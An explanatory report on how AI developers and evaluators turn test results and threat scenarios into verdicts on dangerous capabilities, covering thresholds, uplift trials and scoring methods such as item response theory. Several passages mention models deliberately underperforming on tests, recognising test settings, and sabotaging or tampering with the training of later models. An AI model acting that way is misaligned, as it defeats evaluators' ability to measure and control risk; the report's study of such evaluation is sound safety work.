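# How Tests and Scenarios Are Combined to Judge Whether an AI Model Has Dangerous Capabilities

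## What these assessments decide and what evidence they use

A dangerous-capability assessment is an inquiry into whether an AI model could seriously help someone cause grave harm, or could cause such harm on its own. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. The assessors run tests, work out what particular users could do with the tested abilities, and finish with a summary judgement, a single verdict based on all the evidence, such as "threshold not crossed".

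These assessments help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards or other action become necessary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares the published policies of a dozen developers and lists capability thresholds first among the parts they share. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer undertakes to guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely, restrict what users can get from it, or hold back its release. Developers may also act when the result is uncertain. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

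### Who assesses, and when

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the testing takes place inside the companies. The companies also make the final judgment. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common arrangement in which one team builds the model, another assesses it, and a designated decision-maker weighs the findings and formally accepts any remaining risk.

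When to test for a capability depends on the harm it could cause. People with few resources can misuse a model on a large scale only once it is widely available, so assessors can wait until shortly before release to test for that danger. But a model that acts autonomously could do damage inside the company, and a sophisticated adversary could steal the weights during training, so there is reason to test for some abilities much earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

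Government institutes also test models, but largely on terms the companies set. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research by November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

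Independent evaluators gained more access to AI companies in the same months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, reasoning that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work but can let outsiders see it and report their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff received company hardware and office space and may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of firms but argued that the access falls short of what the company's chief executive had pledged. The assignments also differ from dangerous-capability assessments, and none tests whether a model can help with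 weapons. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards would catch them if they did not.

### Two kinds of evidence

A harmless example shows how the kinds of evidence differ. Suppose a sailing club wants to know whether an AI model would enable people who have never done any woodwork to build a dinghy and cross a lake in it. The club asks the model 200 boatbuilding questions, and it answers 90% correctly. That score is an indicator, which is a measurement, such as a test score or survey percentage, taken as a sign of how capable a model is at one moment. The test takes an afternoon, and the club can repeat it on next year's model to compare the two. But the club can't tell from the score whether the model would enable even one more person to build a dinghy and cross the lake.

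So the club also tries scenario analysis, which means working through a course of events, with actors, steps and obstacles, to see what the model would change. In this scenario, a beginner buys timber, cuts and fits the planks, seals the seams and launches the boat. A boatbuilder tells the club that beginners nearly always fail at the seams. The club can now ask whether the model's advice gets a beginner past that step, and the answer helps the club judge whether the beginner could make the crossing. The scenario assumes that the beginner has a workshop, keeps working for months and cannot buy a cheap kit with the planks already cut. If shops do sell such kits, even good advice from the model may make almost no difference.

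The quiz gives one model a fixed list of questions on a single day, while the scenario includes how people react to setbacks. The beginner whose boat hull leaks comes back with a photograph and asks again, much as an attacker would try another route after a supplier refused an order.

A threat model describes who could cause which harm, and by what steps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the threat model part of the definition of danger, so that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The paper focuses on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* instead explains uplift as assistance beyond a person's existing knowledge,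 which would credit the model with help that a search engine also gives. The benchmark it covers, DualChem, is a standardised test of 600 chemistry questions, on which the best models reach roughly 67% accuracy. These scores are a useful indicator, but measuring uplift would require comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that writers on catastrophic AI risk have become better at building scenarios but have few methods for assigning probabilities to them or ranking them. Uncertainty tends to be described in the narrative rather than quantified, so a decision-maker who must set a threshold can do little with it.

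Military analysts also combine counts with scenarios. Spevacek's *Net Assessment* describes the practice of that name, for which the Pentagon has had an office since 1973, as a long-term comparison of rival powers. Its practitioners look beyond "bean counts", such as the number of missiles on each side, to trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios, including wargames. Tank counts were a poor guide to the outcome of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Armed Forces Journal's *Yoda in the Pentagon* gives Israel 2,100 tanks against 4,500, and 177 against Syria's 1,400 on the northern front, yet Israel won decisively. Analysts who use numbers also still need judgement. Foerster, Barry and colleagues, writing on NATO and the Warsaw Pact, stressed how much small differences in assumptions about subjective inputs can matter. The similarity doesn't imply that AI assessments derive from net assessment, and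 the Frontier Model Forum lists no work on net assessment among the publications behind its guide. Net assessors also aim at a diagnosis, whereas an AI developer needs a yes-or-no answer.

### From a test to a verdict

Suppose a developer asks whether its new model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Experts start with a threat model, a description of how the attack might happen, so that they can choose what to test. Say they choose five tests, four of them question sets on virology and one on diagnosing failed laboratory work. This choice already partly determines the aggregation rule, which is any procedure, stated or unstated, that combines several results or opinions into one. If someone later averages the five scores, knowledge of virology will count four times as much as skill at diagnosing laboratory failures, even though nobody chose that weighting.

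The next step is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or extra training to draw out the most the model can do in a test. A model that refuses to answer scores low, but a determined attacker might remove the refusals, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions with reduced safety restrictions. It also warns of models that underperform deliberately. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which makes low scores harder to trust. The assessors run each test several times, and someone has to decide whether to record the average run or the best one. This is another aggregation rule, and the right choice depends on the threat model. Recording the best run makes sense if attackers can retry freely and recognise a good answer, because they will end up near that result, but not if they have only one chance.

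Some of the indicators that the runs produce may be useless because of saturation, which occurs when models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose the remaining results are 90 out of 100 for virology knowledge and 20 for laboratory diagnosis. Averaging them allows compensation, meaning that a high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another. Whether this is appropriate depends on how the attack works. If the attack can't succeed without the laboratory work, virology knowledge can't make up for the low diagnosis score, and the weakest necessary ability matters most. If the attacker can choose among several routes, the strongest route matters more. Assessors should therefore use the scenario to decide how to combine the scores before they do so.

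Next, the assessors apply the indicators to the scenario. CSIS compares the harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder, to which AI adds some rungs. A novice, a trained virologist and a state laboratory start with different resources, so the same scores can mean something different for each. The assessors then have three answers, and experts probably disagree about each. They may take the worst case, the median opinion, or whatever the meeting settles on, though only the last tends to happen without anyone stating it as a rule.

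Evaluators then compare the indicators with the threshold. This is the least precise step in the procedure, because thresholds are written in words and indicators are numbers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the tests as proxy tasks meant to provide strong evidence of where a model stands relative to a threshold, and acknowledges that thresholds can be fairly abstract. One way to make the comparison more precise is to use a rule-out test, chosen so that failing it is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. Much reasoning about safety relies on this logic. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a key premise is that a model that does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it. That premise is only as reliable as the evaluators' attempts to elicit the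 capability, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

Mixed results are common, and the rule assessors use to interpret them can matter more than any single score. Suppose a model passes the knowledge tests, but novices using it still fail in the laboratory. Assessors who use netting weigh the evidence that the model has crossed the threshold against the evidence that it hasn't to reach one answer, which here might well be "not crossed". A developer may instead ask only whether it can rule the danger out. In that case, one worrying result that nobody can explain away is enough, and the same evidence leads to "treat as crossed".

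The decision-maker then issues the summary judgement, and the safeguards follow. Under some policies, crossing a capability threshold leads to a fixed set of protections, while under others it leads to a second assessment of the risk that remains with protections in place. Some developers apply safeguards strong enough for any plausible result and finish the detailed tests during a limited release, so less depends on the judgement. The Frontier Model Forum says its guide offers no detailed guidance on how to tell when capabilities have become concerning enough to need safeguards.

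### The Frontier Model Forum's three types of assessment

The guide classifies assessments by method. A developer would typically start with the type that needs the fewest resources and move to more demanding ones only if the question is still unanswered. In practice, the types overlap, and developers may run them in parallel.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with earlier ones. It takes days and uses only indicators: benchmarks of biology, software engineering or general knowledge, or measurements during training of how well the model predicts scientific text. It can clear a model that is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or one that is about as capable as a model judged safe with specific safeguards and will have the same safeguards. Any error in the earlier judgment carries over to the new one. Even a large measurement error does no harm when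 a model is far from the threshold for a dangerous ability. The method is less reliable close to the threshold, where developers need it most, because a small benchmark gain there could correspond to a real step towards that ability.

Bottleneck assessments test for a specific ability that experts believe an actor must gain to cause severe harm. The result is still an indicator, but a scenario determines which indicator to measure and how high a score would matter. For weapons, assessors often compare novices using the model with a human expert. If the novices perform well below expert level on key tasks, assessors judge that the bottleneck remains. These assessments are well suited to rule-out tests and take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Their weakness is that they depend on the experts' account of the attack. If the experts name the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and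 still help in a way that nobody examined. An attacker may also combine two models that each fail alone, or wait for better tools to appear after release.

Threat simulation assessments act out a substantial part of the scenario. Novices attempt a safe stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some with ordinary online resources, and the difference in their success directly measures uplift. For autonomous risks, the model itself tries to carry out a complete attack on test software. These assessments come closest to providing evidence about consequences, and they don't require assessors to guess correctly which step is the bottleneck. Their results can differ sharply from those of narrower tests. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the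 internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a multistage task. The first study tested writing a protocol rather than doing the laboratory work, so an assessor who had only that result would have much more alarming evidence than one who had both.

Simulations are imperfect, and their errors run in both directions. The organisers give participants a goal, materials and a laboratory, all of which an attacker would have to find, so the trial can make success look too easy. A small sample, on the other hand, can hide a real effect. Analysts also have no agreed way to convert the measured uplift into a probability of harm. They may multiply it by estimates of how many people would try and how often they would succeed, or they may survey experts and forecasters, but either way they must again choose an aggregation rule.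 These studies are also expensive. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically rather than for each release and carrying the results over to representative models. A verdict on a new model may then rest partly on a trial of an older one. The laboratory trial with 153 participants, for instance, used models from mid-2025.

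## How danger thresholds are defined

The word "threshold" is used for three different things in judging AI models. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, a capability threshold is a level of ability, and a cut-off score is a set score on a particular test. In principle, a developer decides how much risk is tolerable, works out which abilities would push the risk past that limit, and then chooses test scores that would reveal those abilities. In practice, developers mostly write capability thresholds directly, in words, without first setting a risk threshold.

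### From tolerable risk to a test score

Other industries state risk thresholds as numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A comparable rule for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, AI companies did not appear to have such limits.

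A developer needs a risk model to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. The risk model maps the paths from risk factors to harm. The developer uses it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and to identify the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a society will let a model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack. If *n* people attempt one each year and the model raises each person's chance of success by *u*, it adds roughly *n* × *u* to the yearly risk. With 20 attempts a year, *u* can be at most 5 in a million. But nobody knows the number of attempts. If it could be anything from 2 to 200, the limit on *u* could be anything from 50 down to 0.5 in a million.

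Assessors couldn't measure uplift this small anyway. If the model raised the chance of success by 5 in a million, a trial would need to give it to about 200,000 participants to produce one extra success on average. The laboratory trial described earlier had 153 participants in all. Researchers therefore test easier intermediate tasks and estimate the rest of the path to harm.

The link between capability thresholds and test scores is also weak. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a published account of the model's tests, Anthropic lists the scores it considers notable. The cut-off is 0.80 on each of two long virology tasks and 0.221, the average score of human experts, on a virology quiz with images. An RNA sequence design task has two cut-offs, the 75th percentile of human participants and the best participant's score. Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 and 0.89 on the virology tasks and 0.470 on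 the quiz, more than double the expert average.

Expert performance is a sensible reference point, but Anthropic doesn't derive any of these numbers from its weapons thresholds. It gives no calculation that connects a score of 0.80 with the chance that a group of novices could build a weapon. It acknowledges part of this gap by describing the RNA task as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", of the ability to design novel sequences. A high score on such a task therefore doesn't establish that a model has the ability, though a low score is evidence that it doesn't.

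### The case for and against capability thresholds

The main argument for capability thresholds is that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Assessors can test what a model does now, whereas a risk estimate also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, what other tools they have and who might stop them. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but current risk estimates too unreliable to settle decisions. They add that a company with a numerical risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Setting such a limit also requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should matter.

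Capability thresholds don't remove these last two problems. A company that wants its model to stay below a threshold can put little effort into elicitation, and using a phrase such as "catastrophic damages" still requires deciding which harms matter. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company without a stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders find this implicit tolerance hard to scrutinise.

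The main argument against capability thresholds is that capability is only a proxy for risk. If DNA synthesis companies screened their orders better, a novice using the same model would be less likely to succeed, so the risk would fall. Risk could also rise without any change to the model, for instance if someone published a tool that handled the step where the model is weakest. A well-placed capability threshold can therefore become too strict or too lenient within a few years, and capability tests alone would not reveal this.

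Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This seems worthwhile even when risk estimates are poor, because a company that writes them down shows others which assumptions its capability thresholds depend on. Koessler and colleagues also argue that regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

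Regulators have so far also used an even simpler proxy, the amount of training computation. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use such limits only as a first filter, because computation can be measured early but is a very imperfect guide to risk.

### The wording of current thresholds

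Each developer has its own scale. OpenAI's levels are High and Critical, and Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, shows how much a definition can leave to judgement. The company calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. It has one threshold for AI research, which a model can reach in either of two ways.

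| Threshold | What the model could do | Words that need judgement | Fixed reference points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1: known weapons | Help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon | "significantly help", "serious potential" | Training such as an undergraduate science degree |
| CB-2: novel weapons | Replace the rare expertise that a team needs to develop and use a new weapon | "functionally substitute", "primary barrier", "well-resourced" | The best models of 2023 as the baseline; specialists who number in the hundreds; harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
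| AI research: substitution | Do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | "fully substitute" | Cost within a factor of five |
| AI research: acceleration | Double the rate of AI progress | "expect", "plausible", "substantially attributable" | Twice the fastest rate over at least three model generations without significant AI help |

CB-1 is the least specific of the thresholds. It sets no baseline, so assessors must decide whether "significantly help" means compared with a search engine, older models or no help at all. They must also decide how much help is significant. One assessor might require novices to succeed twice as often, while another might accept any improvement that a trial can detect.

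CB-2 is more specific. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes. With the model, the team could do everything from designing an agent to dispersing it, which would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The definition's phrase "functionally substitute" still needs interpretation, because a model might match the specialist in design but fail at production. The definition also leaves out the danger of a model that makes a team's existing specialist, say, three times faster, because the model speeds up the programme without replacing anyone. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty about how much a model may accelerate actors who already have expertise.

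For AI research, the main difficulty is defining what it means to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, so effective scale grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

This is much harder than doubling the pace of research on algorithms. If AI tools doubled that pace while computing power grew as before, algorithms would improve ninefold and effective scale would grow 3 × 9 = 27 times, which is only a year and a half of normal progress. For 81-fold growth in effective scale with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times their usual pace.

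A measured doubling in the pace of progress meets the threshold only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it, rather than extra staff or computing power, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Assessors therefore have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

Another threshold, for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend), depends on both what a system can do and how it is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. The same model might cross this threshold inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of later models, but not in a school. This threshold tracks risk more closely than one based on ability alone, but outsiders can't check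 whether a model crosses it without knowing how the company uses the model.

### Alert thresholds

An alert threshold is set to trigger before a model reaches a capability threshold. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds alongside its critical capability levels. The early warning is useful because developers test only at intervals and may underestimate what a model can do. For example, if a developer retests after every fourfold increase in effective scale, an alert set only a twofold increase below the capability threshold may come too late.

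Anthropic has found the margin hard to choose. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold one. In 2024, the company replaced this with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model, saying in the policy's changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict a precise margin. It also acknowledged then that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026).

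The same revision made the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model with these abilities would have triggered stronger safeguards, but the company later concluded that the abilities, at the level it first considered, did not warrant them.

An alert threshold also stops being useful once every new model exceeds it. The developer then needs a harder test or has to rely on judgement.

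### From ruling thresholds out to assessing overall risk

Anthropic built its first policy, in September 2023, around "if-then" commitments, as the company described them when it announced the 2026 rewrite. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

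In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests may miss new risks or be triggered well before a model is dangerous. Under a later version of the policy, the company could deploy a model if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if the stronger safeguards were already in place.

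By early 2026, Anthropic was finding the first of these arguments hard to make. The lower of its two thresholds for AI research at the time, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. On 10 February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling out the capability was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on that judgement alone.

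Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The capability thresholds now appear mainly in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops.

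An overall assessment can include evidence that a capability threshold leaves out, such as how well safeguards work and how a model tends to behave. It can also record changes in the degree of risk that might not change a capability verdict of "not crossed". For example, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

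But the new approach makes it harder to predict what the company will do. Under the if-then design, an outsider could at least ask whether a model had reached the stated condition. The current policy attaches no probability to "low" or "very low". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

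It also allows arguments from marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what other companies' models already pose. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. But Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry when several companies measure their risk against competitors.

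A few requirements still depend on a yes-or-no verdict. A model that crosses the AI research threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report on it that has significant redactions. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

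### How the definitions measure up to published criteria

Stelling and colleagues require a threshold to do more than describe a dangerous ability. A company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then pair a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk, with a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. For example, a company might commit that once novices with the model succeed at a laboratory task twice as often as novices without it, it will block 99% of expert attempts to bypass its filters. The company should use a risk model to show why that level of protection is enough, include a safety margin, and pause if it can't achieve that protection.

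One study scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Even a company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would score 54% overall and only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes risk tolerance.

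The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but its current thresholds don't fully meet the same criteria either. CB-1 has no measurable risk indicator. It specifies neither a task nor a size of effect, so an assessor could cite either the written-protocol study or the laboratory trial described earlier, which support different conclusions. CB-2 defines the baseline and the team more clearly but has no measure of substitution. The AI research threshold comes closest to meeting the criteria because it specifies a factor of five and a doubled rate of progress, although assessors can't observe everything they would need to apply it.

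Anthropic promises filters for CB-1 at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers. This relative standard prevents the company from making the filters weaker than that version, but it doesn't establish that the first version reduced the risk enough.

High scores on these criteria would not guarantee good thresholds. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. A company could gain points with a precise number that has little connection to harm. Anthropic's objection to fixed tests also has some merit, since a number chosen too early can commit a developer to measuring the wrong thing. However, this risk better supports revising the numbers openly than having none.

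### When a developer changes a threshold

Developers learn about threats as they test models, so some revision of thresholds is reasonable. But when a company revises a threshold that its models are approaching, it may be because the company understands the danger better or because it wants to avoid the consequences of crossing the threshold. Readers can't tell which from the new wording alone.

In May 2026, for example, Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic's one-line explanation in its update log is that the new version better tracks "the threat model of concern". This is plausible. If a lack of specialists prevents most groups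 from developing novel weapons, a model that only saves a team some time is less worrying than one that can replace the missing specialists.

The new wording seems to affect the verdict, which suggests that the threshold itself has moved. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. A model that gives significant uplift would probably have met the old threshold of significant help, unless the old definition had other conditions that the model did not meet.

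Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview supports the more charitable explanation. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of that model's system card, the model was the first that Anthropic assessed under the February policy, before the wording changed. Anthropic judged it to be below CB-2, so the company didn't need the new definition to clear its strongest model at the time.

The AI research threshold has changed more often. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the growth of AI capabilities. In April, Anthropic specified the growth of capabilities, which is usually harder to double. In July, it added that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. The company reasons that such a trend might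 continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.

That explanation is coherent and far more detailed than the one for CB-2. But if a shortage of chips halved the rate of progress while AI doubled it, the two effects would cancel out and the threshold would remain uncrossed. If the shortage then ended, progress could double quickly, with AI already doing much of the research. Both revisions also exclude cases that a reader of the February text might have counted as crossings.

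Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent of the entry-level research threshold, though the company notes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. In February, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. The company kept much of the work that a crossing would have triggered, although the timing alone makes it look as if it relaxed its standards. A crossing would have required Anthropic to make a case about the risks of misaligned models. It had already begun publishing such reports without waiting for a crossing, and the current policy requires an analysis of those risks in every Risk Report.

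Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new AI research wording harder to follow but acceptable. He thinks the substitution of experts is a reasonable main scenario for CB-2, but worries about looking only at that path. He expects leading developers to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed it when the model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially in response to a pending event.

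Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily distinguish adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes both, along with marked-up versions of most revisions, so outsiders can see the direction of each change. But a short reason such as the one for CB-2 gives them little to check. Knowing when the company began drafting the change and which test results it had by then would help. New findings about how attackers work would be evidence of adaptation, particularly if the company had consulted outside experts who had not seen the model's scores. Reducing safeguards at the same time would be evidence against it.

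After a company changes a threshold, the most useful evidence would be a verdict on its next few models under both the old and new wordings. The company could state whether each model would have crossed the old threshold and what safeguards would have followed. If the verdicts differed, the company would have to defend the difference with evidence about the threat; otherwise, the revision would matter little. This comparison is especially important at Anthropic because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report and also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve.

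## Turning test results into indicators and combined scores

To compare test results with its thresholds, a developer has to reduce thousands of attempts to a few figures. A cyber test might contain 80 tasks, from textbook exercises to attacks on a defended network, and the developer might run each one 20 times. The simplest indicator is the share of the 1,600 attempts that succeed, but this depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. Adding 40 easy tasks would raise the share even though the model hasn't changed.

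### Reading a capability level from a curve

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, describes one way to turn test results into a capability level in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. It groups tasks by difficulty, runs each task several times and plots the success rate at each difficulty level. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

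Adding easy tasks no longer raises the result, but the chosen rate strongly affects it. Here are invented success rates for two models at eight levels of difficulty.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Model Y | 90% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 5% |

If we draw straight lines between the points and use a preset rate of 50%, model X reaches level 4.6 and model Y reaches 3.7. At a rate of 10%, X reaches 5.6 and Y reaches 7.3. Which model counts as more capable therefore depends on the preset rate. Y is less reliable on ordinary tasks but occasionally does things that X almost never does.

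The right threshold for a model's success rate depends on the attacker, and so does the choice between recording the model's average run and its best. An attacker who can retry freely has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts at 10% each, so 10% is a high rate in that case. If the first failure would alert the defenders, a threshold of 50% or even 90% makes more sense.

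Low success rates also take more runs to measure. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and assessors need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. They can pool the tasks at each level to get more data, but then their result depends on someone's judgment that those tasks are equally hard.

Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses nuance but argues that decisions often require one. Reporting the level at two rates, such as 10% and 50%, would preserve much of that nuance with almost no extra work, because the assessors have already drawn the curve.

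### Item response theory

Irregular's method needs tasks whose difficulty someone has already defined. Item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical models from psychology and educational testing, instead estimates difficulty from the answers. Given a table of which models answered which questions correctly, it estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model on the same scale. A common version uses this formula:

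P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50% for any value of a. With a = 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% of the time when it is one unit below.

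Under this formula, the capability level also depends on the preset success rate. If all the tasks have the same discrimination, a, the success rate falls to 50% at a difficulty of θ and to 10% at a difficulty of θ + 2.2/a. Lowering the preset rate from 50% to 10% therefore raises the capability level by 1.1 units when a = 2 and by 4.4 units when a = 0.5. The choice of rate matters most for tests on which performance declines gradually as difficulty increases.

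IRT also measures how much each question reveals about a model's ability, a quantity called information that equals a²P(1 − P). Suppose a = 1 and the model's ability is 2. A question of difficulty 2 gives P = 0.5 and information of 0.25. A question of difficulty −3 gives P = 0.993 and information of only 0.007, because the assessors could have predicted that the model would answer correctly. They would need about 38 such questions to learn as much as from one question of difficulty 2.

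Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 questions of difficulty 2, the standard error is 0.2. With 100 questions of difficulty −3, the test is saturated. The model scores about 99%, which looks precise, but the standard error is 1.2. Questions can also be too hard to be useful. At difficulty 7, the model nearly always fails, and the information per question is again 0.007.

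Raising the discrimination to 2 quadruples the information from the well-matched question, to 1.0, but cuts the information from the easy one to about 0.0002. A test made of sharply discriminating questions can therefore work very well for one generation of models and provide almost no information about the next. The best questions for a rule-out test have a difficulty close to the threshold, since they are the most informative about models near it. But nobody knows where a phrase such as "significantly help" falls on the ability scale.

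### What IRT changes, and what it assumes

Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that an ordinary average treats every question as equally informative. Under item response theory (IRT), two models with the same number of correct answers can have different estimated abilities. For example, a test might have four questions of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 0.5 and two with a discrimination of 2. If one model answers only the first pair correctly and another answers only the second pair correctly, both score two out of four, but their estimated abilities are −0.86 and +0.86 respectively.

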